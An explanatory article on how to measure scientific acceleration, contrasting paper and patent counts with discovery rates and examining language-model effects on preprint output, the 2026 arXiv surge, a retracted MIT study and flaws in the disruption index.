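# What counts as scientific acceleration: output counts and discovery rates

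## Output, discovery and acceleration: what the words mean

Scientific acceleration is a rise in the rate at which science makes progress. Metascience, the field that uses research methods to study research itself, has mostly tried to measure that rate by counting publications. Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered this approach, argued in the mid-twentieth century that the literature grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its existing size. The subject has become more pressing now that researchers use artificial intelligence (AI), especially language models, to search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft manuscripts. Researchers who adopt these tools tend to publish more, but whether the world learns more as a result depends heavily on what one counts.

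An output count is a tally of research products, such as papers, patents or lines of code, regardless of whether they are correct or important. The discovery rate is the number of new, confirmed additions to public knowledge per unit of time.

### Level, rate and acceleration

A field's stock of knowledge is everything it has established so far. The discovery rate is how fast that stock grows, and acceleration is an increase in that rate. A field that makes 20 discoveries every year keeps adding to its stock but is not accelerating. The table shows an invented field of this kind that starts with 500 discoveries.

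| Year | Papers that year | Discoveries that year | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 520 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1,190 | 20 | 540 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1,410 | 20 | 560 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 1,680 | 20 | 580 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 20 | 600 | 3.4% |

Output doubles in four years while the discovery rate stays flat, so the number of papers per discovery rises from 50 to 100. Economists usually track progress in percentages, as in the last column, and by that standard the field is slowing down. To keep its stock growing at 4%, it would have to make 23 or 24 discoveries in year five. A claim that science is accelerating or has stalled therefore means little unless its author says which of the two rates is meant.

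The usual sign of acceleration is a slope break, a visible change in the trend of a time series. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) looked for such breaks in the cumulative number of publications in four literature databases. The stock of publications grew by 2.87% a year from 1675 to 1809, by 5.62% during the industrial revolution, by 3.78% between 1881 and 1952, and by 5.08% since 1952. (A growth rate *g* gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which is 14 years for 5.08%.) These slope breaks in output need not be slope breaks in discovery. Publication slowed during the Second World War, but research continued, and Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz write that it was possibly even more vigorous. Much of it was secret, and some of it contributed to discoveries after the war.

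A small acceleration in growth makes a large difference to the eventual level if it lasts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Jones (2025) calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with roughly 15 times at the old rate. Jones also gives a reason to expect some accelerations to fade. In areas such as computer chips and the wider economy, each further percentage gain gets harder as the level rises, so a burst of AI capability would probably raise growth more at first than later.

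### Faster scientists, faster fields, faster economies

"AI speeds up research" can be a claim about a person, a discipline or a country's income. Forecasters call the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output "uplift", and the factor by which it raises the speed of a whole field the "progress multiplier". The two can differ widely.

Scientific output grew greatly over the past century without individual scientists publishing faster. In *A Century of Science*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2017) analysed 89 million papers from 1900 to 2015 and found that the yearly number of papers doubled every 12 years and the number of authors every 11. The average author put their name to about two papers a year throughout, but this counts a paper with six authors six times. When each paper is counted only once, the yearly number of papers per author fell by half between the 1900s and the 2000s.

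With AI the gap seems to run in the opposite direction. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) report an analysis by Hao and co-authors of 41.3 million natural science papers. Researchers who did AI-augmented work published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63%. These associations don't prove that AI caused the gains, since ambitious people may adopt new tools sooner. The Programmable Mutter blog essay *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* also cautions against inferring causation. Even if AI did cause an individual's gains, they could come partly at other researchers' expense, since a citation to one paper may be one that another paper loses.

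Faster work on some tasks also need not make a whole field much faster. Jones models research as a set of interdependent tasks, so the overall gain depends on how they combine. If they combined as in an ordinary average, an enormous gain at one task would raise the whole enormously. In a harmonic mean, the smallest values dominate, so the slow tasks become bottlenecks that limit the speed of the whole. If two equally weighted tasks both run at speed 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Estimates across hundreds of fields, from Jones's earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, put the median field near the harmonic case. On that assumption, if machines account for a third of research spending, making them infinitely productive at their present tasks would multiply the rate of progress by only 2.25.

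Jones gives an example from his own field, economics. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up in anything like that proportion. The ceiling rises if machines take over tasks that people now perform. Jones's formula allows a gain of up to 4 times if very capable AI takes on 25% of the human tasks, and up to 225 times if it takes on 90%. So optimists and sceptics disagree largely about the share of tasks that AI can take over, and much less about how capable it is at the tasks it already has.

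The averaging happens a second time between the field and the economy, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Overall growth depends more on the sectors that advance slowly than on those that advance quickly. This helps reconcile two forecasts that Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) compare in *AI in Science*, one about a single field and the other about the whole economy. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The economist Daron Acemoglu puts AI's total contribution to productivity over a decade at no more than 0.66%. The two do disagree about how much AI will speed up science, because Acemoglu does not expect large advances of that sort within ten years and explicitly leaves them out of his estimate.

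### Research input and research productivity

Research input means the researchers, computing power and equipment that go into research. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by that input. Suppose 100 researchers make 20 discoveries a year, or 0.2 each, and some years later 200 researchers make 20 a year, or 0.1 each. The rate of progress is the same, but input has doubled, so research productivity has halved.

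Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen across the industries, products and firms they examined.

Research productivity also depends on what counts as "progress" in the numerator. Bloom and his co-authors use percentage growth, so constant productivity means that a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. Agrawal and colleagues adopt this definition but observe in a footnote that it is demanding, and that new ideas per researcher might be a more natural measure. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 researchers add 40 ideas to a stock of 1,000, and 150 researchers later add 90 to a stock of 3,000.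 Ideas per researcher have risen from 0.4 to 0.6, but growth has fallen from 4% to 3% while the workforce has grown by half, so productivity in Bloom's sense has halved. Agrawal and colleagues name semiconductors as a case where ideas per researcher have probably risen. The decline in productivity is also disputed. Castellacci and colleagues note objections that ideas are getting easier to produce and that the measurement is flawed, and replies to those objections.

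AI also complicates the choice of denominator. If a laboratory replaces half its staff with computing power and makes as many discoveries as before, its discoveries per researcher double, even though part of its spending has only shifted from salaries to computing. Jones avoids this problem by measuring progress per dollar of research spending.

### From idea to use

Research starts as an idea. Someone tries to carry it out and writes a paper, and other people may then confirm the result and use it. Most ideas drop out along the way, and each candidate measure of scientific progress applies to a different stage.

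Paper counts measure research at the point of publication, as do novelty indices, which score how unusual a paper's text or references are. Patent counts measure a separate output alongside papers, since a patent records a claim to an invention that may never be made or sold. The disruption index scores whether later work cites a paper instead of its predecessors or together with them, so it can't be calculated until those later papers exist. It measures uptake among researchers but not confirmation, because people can and do cite results that nobody has checked. Counts of validated discoveries include only claims that have passed an independent check of truth and novelty. Measures of downstream use cover the final stage, when others build on a result, ship it, prescribe it or exploit it. Time to result differs from the other measures because it is a duration, running from the posing of a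 question to a checked answer.

Agrawal and colleagues divide the early part of the chain more finely, into generating a question, an idea and a design, and then testing. In their formula, overall productivity is the product of the productivities at these four stages, so their model predicts larger gains from partial automation than Jones's does. If the design stage became ten times as productive and nothing else changed, overall productivity would rise tenfold, whereas a harmonic mean would soon level off. If the extra designs halved the productivity of testing, overall productivity would still rise fivefold. Which formula fits a given field is an empirical question that depends on whether the later stages can handle the extra output from the earlier ones.

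There are already signs in publishing that confirming results is getting harder as the number of papers increases. *AI in scientific publishing*, a July 2026 piece in *Science*, describes rigorous human checking of AI-generated papers as a growing bottleneck that makes the whole process slower and more expensive.

One could add understanding as a further link between confirmation and use. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) contrasts two accounts of scientific progress. On the knowledge-based account, every correct new result is progress. On the understanding-based account, which the paper adopts, a correct result is only potential progress until members of the research community can explain it, criticise it and build on it. The difference hardly mattered while people made nearly all the discoveries and had to understand them along the way. If AI systems verify results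 faster than people can absorb them, the discovery rate defined above, which follows the knowledge-based account, could rise steeply while human understanding grows slowly.

### The production-progress paradox

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the early and late parts of the chain at the centre of the debate. They treat production, which is what researchers turn out, mainly papers, as fundamentally different from progress, which comes from breakthroughs in understanding. Their example is plate tectonics. Before geologists grasped that continents move, they explained mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and more papers on cooling would not have led them to the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox" in which publication grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015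 while actual progress, "by any available measure", stayed constant or even slowed. They think AI is likely to widen the gap, for reasons covered in a later section.

This claim needs testing, and its two parts are not equally well supported. Narayanan and Kapoor later write that the decline of progress relative to inputs seems very clear but that the picture at the aggregate level is less so. The fall in research productivity is therefore well supported, but it is harder to show that progress itself has been flat or falling. Their evidence for that includes a finding that the yearly number of breakthroughs has stayed roughly constant. The invented field in the table follows the same pattern, with no acceleration but a stock of knowledge that grows every year. They also concede that all their metrics are flawed proxies.

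### Four tests for a measure

The flaws fall into a few types, so the same tests can be applied to any measure. The most basic test is validity, meaning whether the number tracks what it stands for. The disruption index fails this test in at least one conspicuous case. It does not class the paper on AlphaFold as disruptive, although AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Publication counts also have a validity problem. Bornmann and colleagues grant that an "increase in numbers" may not mean an increase in knowledge that anyone can act on.

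A measure of scientific progress should also stay accurate when people are rewarded for raising it. Universities hire and promote by publication counts because papers are easier to count than progress, and researchers respond by, for instance, splitting one study into as many papers as they can. Peter Higgs, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, said he would not be considered productive enough to get an academic job today. Resistance to this kind of gaming matters more once AI makes passable papers easy to write.

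Measures that are hard to game tend to be slow. Hardly anyone can engineer a Nobel Prize, but the prize may arrive decades after the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis by the economist Matt Clancy in which the share of prize-winning discoveries that were less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. Either great discoveries have become rarer or recognition takes longer, and the figure alone doesn't show which. A measure this slow can't yet be used to assess work that researchers did with AI in 2025 and 2026.

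The last test is a stable baseline, meaning that the number should change only when the science does. Citation scores drift as citing habits change, which is a standard objection to the disruption index. Even the 500-fold figure is uncertain. Compounding the growth rates of Bornmann and colleagues from 1900 to 2015 gives an increase of roughly 150-fold. Their rates describe the accumulated stock of publications, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but the choice of database probably matters too. The growth chart in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses data from Dong and colleagues, who drew on Microsoft's academic database. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that this database favours publications with a digital footprint. If it misses old papers more often than new ones, its count grows faster than the literature did.

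## Counting papers and patents

A paper count is the number of manuscripts that were finished and accepted by a journal or website. Besides the choice of database, a few choices about what to count can create a trend or hide one.

### Choices that move a paper count

The choice that matters most is how to credit co-authors. Whole counting gives every author a full paper, while fractional counting gives each of *n* authors 1/*n* of one. Suppose 100 researchers write 100 papers a year in pairs, so that each has their name on two papers. If they move to teams of four and still write 100 papers, whole counting doubles everyone's output to four, while fractional counting leaves it at one. The same choice arises when counting by country. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics, credits a paper by two American authors and one Chinese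 author once to each country.

An average per author also depends on which authors it includes. If it covers only active authors, meaning those with at least one paper that year, an influx of newcomers can change the average even if nobody publishes faster or slower. Following a fixed group avoids this, but its members get older, and some begin to be listed on papers from their own laboratories and students.

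Paper counts also depend on whether they include preprints, which authors in many fields post publicly before peer review. The largest preprint server, arXiv, covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, while bioRxiv covers biology and SSRN the social sciences. Preprint counts are more up to date than counts of reviewed papers, but they cover the sciences unevenly. According to 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), a summary of reporting in *Nature*, about 65% of physicists and astronomers surveyed in 2021 and 2022 planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, compared with under 10% of researchers in medicine.

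Peer review seems to change the papers it accepts fairly little. The neuroscientist Ruslan Rust and his colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their reviewed versions and found substantial changes to the main conclusions in only 10%. They compared only abstracts and included only preprints that journals had accepted. Preprints that journals never accept probably account for more of the difference between preprint counts and journal paper counts.

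Monthly paper counts can mislead when they use the date of the latest revision instead of the date of first submission. A 2023 paper revised in January 2026 is counted in January 2026 instead of its original month, so recent months always look busier. In February 2026 the mathematician Peter Woit searched arXiv by latest revision date and counted 1,137 papers in high-energy physics theory for January, up 73% from 659 a year earlier (Woit 2026, *Looks Like it is Happening…*). By first submission date, the count rose 13%, from 544 to 617. Fowlie (2026), in *Curious trends in arXiv submission data*, showed that a constant flow of about 250 new papers a month would also produce an apparent surge in revisions.

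Missing data can also distort publication counts. In Stanford HAI's figures, the share of AI publications with no known country jumped to 39.3% in 2024, probably because the underlying database changed its coverage. The American share fell by three percentage points that year, and some of that fall may be due to American papers losing their country label.

### The gain per author

The clearest evidence that language models raise individual researchers' output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues' *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025). They gathered about 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024, and searched the abstracts for signs of language model use.

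Their detector works on word frequencies. They took abstracts from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, had the model GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and estimated how often each word occurs in the human sentences and in the rewritten ones. They then treated each later abstract as a mixture of the two and looked for the machine share α that fits its sentences best. In symbols, they chose the α between 0 and 1 that maximises

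Σ log[(1 − α)·P(xᵢ) + α·Q(xᵢ)],

where P and Q are the probabilities of sentence xᵢ under human and machine word frequencies. If α came out above 0.1, they classed the paper as written with help from a language model, and its authors as adopters from that month on.

Kusumegi and colleagues then ran an event study, which compares people before and after a particular event. They tracked the monthly output of authors with at least four works from 2018 to 2021, covering January 2022 to June 2024. They compared the change in each adopter's output with the change among authors who had no flagged abstract. This removes fixed differences between people, since some always publish more, and shocks that hit everyone in the same month. They also left out the core AI subfields, whose own boom might have inflated the result, and the month of adoption, when an adopter by definition posts a paper.

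| Server | Preprints gathered | Gain for adopters | Extra papers per year | Average papers per author, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1.2 million | 36.2% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 221,000 | 52.9% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 676,000 | 59.8% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

The percentage gain and the number of extra papers rank the servers in opposite orders. The number of extra papers comes from a simpler regression, which Kusumegi and colleagues trust less because paper counts don't follow a normal distribution. Still, 0.55 extra papers against an average of 1.83 is a gain of 30%, half the SSRN percentage that people are likely to quote. The evidence that there was a gain is much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

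The gain held under many changes of method. It was positive in 138 of 148 arXiv fields and remained when each author got only fractional credit for a paper. It was largest where writing in English takes the most effort. On bioRxiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 89.3%, compared with 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern suggests that much of the gain comes from easier writing. If so, scientists may be publishing more of their existing research without doing more research.

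Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reading needs assumptions that are hard to satisfy. Their adopters were self-selected, as were those in the analysis by Hao and co-authors. The detector uses only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used the model, and almost certainly misses authors who edit the machine's text heavily. Its scores correlate fairly well on arXiv with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector (0.64), but only weakly with those of another research method (0.15 to 0.30). When that other method is used to date adoption, output on bioRxiv and SSRN begins to jump before the estimated month of adoption. Kusumegi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method detects adoption late, but the same pattern would appear if authors adopted language models when their output was already rising.

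Another problem is that the detector can flag authors only if they post something, so prolific authors are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this only in general terms, noting that adoption time may depend on productivity. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of purely human abstracts, someone who posts one paper after ChatGPT's release has a 5% chance of being misclassified as an adopter, and someone who posts ten has a 40% chance. Authors who post nothing after 2022 can only be placed in the comparison group. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from how authors are classified. A stricter threshold for α did give smaller gains, which fits this explanation, but it also fits the one Kusumegi and colleagues prefer, that a strict threshold puts real adopters into the comparison group. Their check on high-confidence cases gave slightly larger gains,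 but it doesn't rule out misclassification, because prolific authors are also the most likely to have an ambiguous abstract and so be dropped from the comparison group.

The same study's finding about quality is less disputed. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the preprint had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in referees' scores, using about 28,000 reports on submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Elaborate prose used to be weak evidence that somebody had taken care over the work, but a language model can now produce it without that care. Editors who relied on it are losing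 a quick way to filter manuscripts just as they have more to sort.

### Why the field totals looked flat

The total number of papers had mostly not jumped by early 2026, despite authors' estimated gains of a third or more. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham looked for an explosion in his own discipline and, in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv* (2026), reported a clear acceleration only on SSRN. Machine-learning papers, where he would have expected the biggest jump, grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. SSRN's total also needs careful interpretation because the server takes in papers passed on by journals such as *The Lancet*. Kusumegi and colleagues removed these from their author analysis because they could distort comparisons over time.

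Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, extended the search to all of arXiv, using about 20 years of records and the full text of some 70,000 papers. The artificial intelligence section, cs.AI, had more than quadrupled in recent years. Elsewhere the acceleration was slight, recent and confined to a few fields. Brand suggests that the biggest effect of language models on open academic science so far may be more research about language models.

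Brand's per-author results depend on how credit is assigned. Among people who had posted on arXiv before 2020, the number of papers bearing each person's name rose steeply after 2022. When credit for each paper was split among its authors, the number was lower and nearly flat, so most of the apparent gain came from larger teams. New authors also showed no real change, though one would expect them to be the most eager users of AI.

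Papers had not become fuller or more reliable. The number of theorems and other formal results per paper was flat, both in absolute terms and per 10,000 words. To see whether authors were using AI to check their proofs before posting, Brand had AI agents running GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs, with GPT-5.5 rechecking a random subset. If authors were doing this, the errors that AI can catch should have become rarer. If anything, they became more common in 2025, including slips in algebra that look easy to fix. Brand did not verify the flagged errors himself, and false alarms would inflate the measured error rate. They would distort the trend only if they had also become more frequent over time, for instance because the style of proofs had changed.

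The two studies can be reconciled because Kusumegi and colleagues estimate how much adopters' output rose relative to other authors', while Brand describes all authors together. If 1,000 authors write two papers a year each, and a fifth of them adopt a language model and increase their output by 36.2%, the total rises by about 7%, from 2,000 papers to 2,145. That increase, spread over a year and a half, is hard to distinguish from ordinary growth. Adopters can also gain relative to other authors without any rise in the total, if non-adopters slow down or if adopters take on work that others would have done.

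The samples also differ. Kusumegi and colleagues studied established authors outside AI. They still found a gain among adopters after dividing credit for each paper among its coauthors, so bigger teams can't explain all of it. Brand's flat trend averages adopters and non-adopters together, which would dilute an effect limited to some of them.

### The surge of 2026

The totals did not stay flat. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement on arXiv's blog, gives 9,869 arXiv submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* adds 26,646 for September 2025. The September figure grew by roughly 10% a year from 2016 to 2024, then by 30% in one year and 51% in the next, a clear break in the trend. Growth across all preprint servers has been slower. According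 to 72news.ru, *Nature* estimates more than 900,000 preprints on the most popular servers in 2026, 25% more than in 2025. That count includes duplicates that authors posted on several servers.

The break is sharpest in mathematics. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 survey of public data on discoveries, gives a monthly average of 368 arXiv submissions in combinatorics for 2025. The count was 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July. High-energy theory, Woit's field, followed with a real increase by the summer, after the false alarm in February. Woit's later post, *HEP-TH and AI*, which counts by first submission, puts submissions in the field about a third above earlier years over three months of 2026, and 49% above the previous year in August.

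The surge has made part of Brand's June analysis out of date. Growth is no longer confined to AI research, although AI research still leads it. The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet, reports that cs.AI grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026 while other sections doubled. Since arXiv as a whole grew 1.96-fold, the other sections together must have somewhat less than doubled. Boboris also describes a sharp increase in monthly submissions per author across open repositories, which Brand's data did not show. The larger number of papers does not overturn Brand's separate findings on theorems and proof errors.

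*How much has discovery accelerated?* cautions that submissions can't be used as an index of discoveries. According to The Insider, arXiv moderators increasingly see thin papers on narrow topics and single studies split into several papers. Some of the new mathematics papers contain correct solutions to known problems. But Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, objects that their makeshift writing explains too little for people to understand the result, and he told RMF24 that nobody can now look through all the new papers each day without help from AI. A count of papers, even of correct ones, doesn't show how hard they are to understand or keep up with.

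Preprint servers have begun to restrict submissions, which changes what a count of papers measures. In May 2026 arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if their papers contained clear evidence of unchecked AI text, such as invented references. After the suspension, they would need a peer-reviewed acceptance before posting again (ETV Bharat, 2026). Since 1 October arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month. The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted in *The arXiv limit*. October still set a record of 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Either most of the growth comes from people who submit no more than two papers a month, or the workaround is common.

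Some papers may also move to other sites. RMF24 describes a new one, Hexagon, that collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" which still need checking. If arXiv's growth slows in 2027, the tighter rules and rival outlets will be as plausible an explanation as any change in research.

### What a patent count records

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Before granting one, an examiner must decide that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person, and that the application explains how to make it. This check is stricter than the screening for a preprint. However, the examiner compares the claims with earlier documents and normally doesn't run experiments, so a grant doesn't guarantee that the invention works well. A court may also cancel the patent later. An application shows only that someone thought it was worth the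 cost of filing.

Companies file patents partly for reasons that have little to do with how much they invent. A large portfolio can block competitors, deter lawsuits or serve as a bargaining chip when two firms license each other's technology, and one product may generate hundreds of patents. Other firms keep their best ideas secret and file nothing. Government subsidies also affect the totals. Chinese local authorities subsidised patents for years, until the national patent office told them in 2021 to phase the payments out.

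China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, which warns that patent standards and laws vary across countries. Stanford HAI's count of AI patents rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, an average of about 29% a year, though it grew only 8.2% in the last year. The count covers patents on AI technology, such as a system that allocates computing resources across a cluster and a headset that builds stereoscopic images from camera feeds. It would normally exclude a patent on a better battery material that an inventor found using AI. The count therefore measures activity in the AI industry, much as the number of cs.AI papers measures activity in AI research, and provides little evidence about whether AI speeds up invention in general.

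Patent counts also lag behind research. Offices usually publish an application 18 months after its first filing and take longer to grant it, and the patent data in Stanford HAI's 2026 report end in 2024. Many patents granted that year came from applications filed before ChatGPT existed. Grant counts will take years to reflect work that researchers did with 2026 tools.

The rules on AI-assisted inventions are changing. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor in the United States. Under the patent office's February 2024 guidance, the test was whether a person had contributed significantly to each claim. In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance and told examiners to treat AI systems as tools and apply the ordinary test of who conceived the invention. A rise in patents on AI-assisted work after such a change could come from more inventions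 or from applicants feeling safer about filing. Applicants also have little reason to disclose that they used AI.

Economists have long tried to correct for the uneven value of patents by weighting them by forward citations, the references they receive from later patents. This weighting changes the ranking of countries. The United States accounts for 12.1% of the AI patents granted in 2024 but 51.9% of forward citations, while China has 29.8% of the citations. Part of this contrast arises because the citation shares cover patents granted from 2010 to 2024. The American share of grants was as high as 42.8% in 2015, so the older patents, which have had the most time to collect citations, are disproportionately American.

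Stanford HAI adds that inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country and that researchers dispute how well citations track technological impact. Weighting patents by citations also adds a further wait after the grant. Most AI patents that receive a citation get their first within two to three years. One advantage of the citation data over a plain tally is that they group filings into families, so an invention protected in five countries counts once instead of five times.

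### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that seemed to overcome most of these difficulties. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described how a large American company gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing new materials, in randomly ordered waves. The scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes using the new materials.

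The design was attractive because it seemed to offer causal evidence from a real laboratory and the three figures covered the stages from discovery to use. The gain shrank at each stage, as one would expect if later stages are harder to speed up. Newspapers quoted the results widely, and the MIT economists Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper.

In May 2025 MIT announced that, after an internal review, it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv to withdraw the paper and said that the author was no longer at the university. It did not publish the details of the review, citing privacy rules.

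Careful economists had read the paper without stopping it, and more sophisticated statistics would not have helped, because the problem was in the data. The paper did not name the company, and outsiders had neither the list of materials nor the patent numbers. Patent applications usually become public, so if the firm had been named, sceptics could have checked at least one of the three gains. MIT's statement discredits what had been the best-known estimate of how much AI helps materials scientists, and the 44% and 39% figures have no sound data behind them. The statement is not evidence that AI fails to help.

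## Novelty, disruption and breadth measured from citations and text

Counting papers or patents gives a routine result the same weight as a breakthrough. Experts can't rate millions of papers, so metascientists use database records of the references a paper lists, the later papers that cite it, and the wording of its title and abstract. From these they calculate scores for disruption, novelty and breadth (the range of topics a set of papers covers). Research that uses AI does well on some of these scores and badly on others.

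### How the disruption index works

The idea behind the disruption index is that when a paper replaces older work, later authors cite it and stop citing what it replaced. To score a paper, one collects the later papers that appeared within a fixed window, usually five years, and sorts them into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The score is

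D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

The disruption index runs from −1, when every later paper that cites a given paper also cites its predecessors, to 1, when no later paper cites those predecessors. Many researchers call it the CD index, or CD₅ when the window is five years.

| Case | F | B | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.2 |
| Later authors write longer reference lists | 40 | 40 | 120 | 0 |
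| Database lacks the paper's references | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row D is 40/200, so the paper is mildly disruptive. In the second row, 20 of the 60 authors who had cited only this paper also add a courtesy citation to an older source. The paper's score drops to zero, although their opinion of it has not changed. In the last row the database has no record of what the paper cited, so no later paper can match one of its references. All 80 citing papers therefore count toward F, and the paper gets the highest possible score.

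R appears only in the denominator, so it pulls scores towards zero when a paper's predecessors are popular. If R were 320 in the original case, D would be 0.1. Some researchers leave R out, which would give the same paper a score of 0.5, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable in size.

### The reported decline

The index became famous through the finding that its average had declined over the long run. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.5 million American patents from 1976 to 2010, then repeated the analysis on four other collections of papers. A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023).

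Two papers that led to Nobel Prizes illustrate the index. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA superseded rival models, such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, and scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper used established theorems to build a method for calculating the structure of electrons, which made those theorems more useful, and scores −0.22. Both papers received more than a hundred citations within five years. A low score means that a paper consolidated earlier work, which can be just as valuable as overturning it.

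The average score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For drug and medical patents, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. Most of the drop came early in each series, and the patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

Park and colleagues looked for the same trend in language. Titles came to use fewer distinct words relative to their total number of words, and verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to "improve" and "use". The first change is weaker evidence than it looks because larger sets of titles repeat common words more. The share of distinct words therefore falls as a literature grows, unless one compares samples of equal size. The change in verbs doesn't have this problem, but it is harder to interpret.

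They also found that authors increasingly cited their own papers, older sources and a less varied set of earlier work, and that all three habits were associated with lower scores.

A less discussed finding by Park and colleagues is that the number of papers and patents with very high scores stayed almost constant, although the fields that produced them changed. As in the earlier example of a field with 20 discoveries every year, their share fell because the literature kept growing. Park and colleagues conclude that a falling average is compatible with continuing breakthroughs, such as the measurement of gravitational waves and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. The yearly number of highly disruptive papers is much closer to a discovery rate than the average score is, and by that measure discovery neither slowed nor accelerated.

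### Missing references and longer reference lists

Missing reference lists had a large effect on the measured decline in disruptiveness. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that the published charts of the score distribution had no papers at exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped the largest values, hiding 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that were still included in the averages.

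In SciSciNet, an open citation database, Holst and colleagues found that about 8.9 million of 39.9 million papers had a disruption score of exactly 1, and that 97% of those had no recorded references. They then checked the original documents of 100 such papers and 100 such patents. 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did list references, which the database had missed.

Old records are more often incomplete than new ones, and this alone can produce a decline in the average score. Suppose 30% of the papers from an early year have no recorded references and score 1, while the rest average 0.02, giving an overall average of 0.31. If better record-keeping later cuts the share with missing references to 3%, the average falls to 0.05 with no change in how scientists work. When Holst and colleagues removed the records that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially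 for patents.

Park and colleagues had run checks that might have caught this. One was a regression controlling for the number of references, but it assumed a smooth effect, whereas the score jumps when the number is zero. Adding a separate indicator for zero references raised the share of variation explained from 15% to 95% for papers and from 10% to 52% for patents. Another check compared the real scores with those from networks with randomly shuffled citations. The shuffling kept each paper's number of references, so papers with none still scored 1, and the random networks showed almost the same decline as the real ones.

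A separate objection is that citation inflation, the growth in citations as papers multiply and reference lists lengthen, biases the index. Alexander Petersen and two co-authors argued this in 2024, and *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) lists it among several technical faults. The mechanism is the same as in the second row of the table. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has a 3% chance of also citing any given one of its references. If the paper has 10 references, about 59 of its 80 citing papers will cite none of them. If it has 23, only about 40 will. Longer lists also raise R, which pushes any remaining score towards zero.

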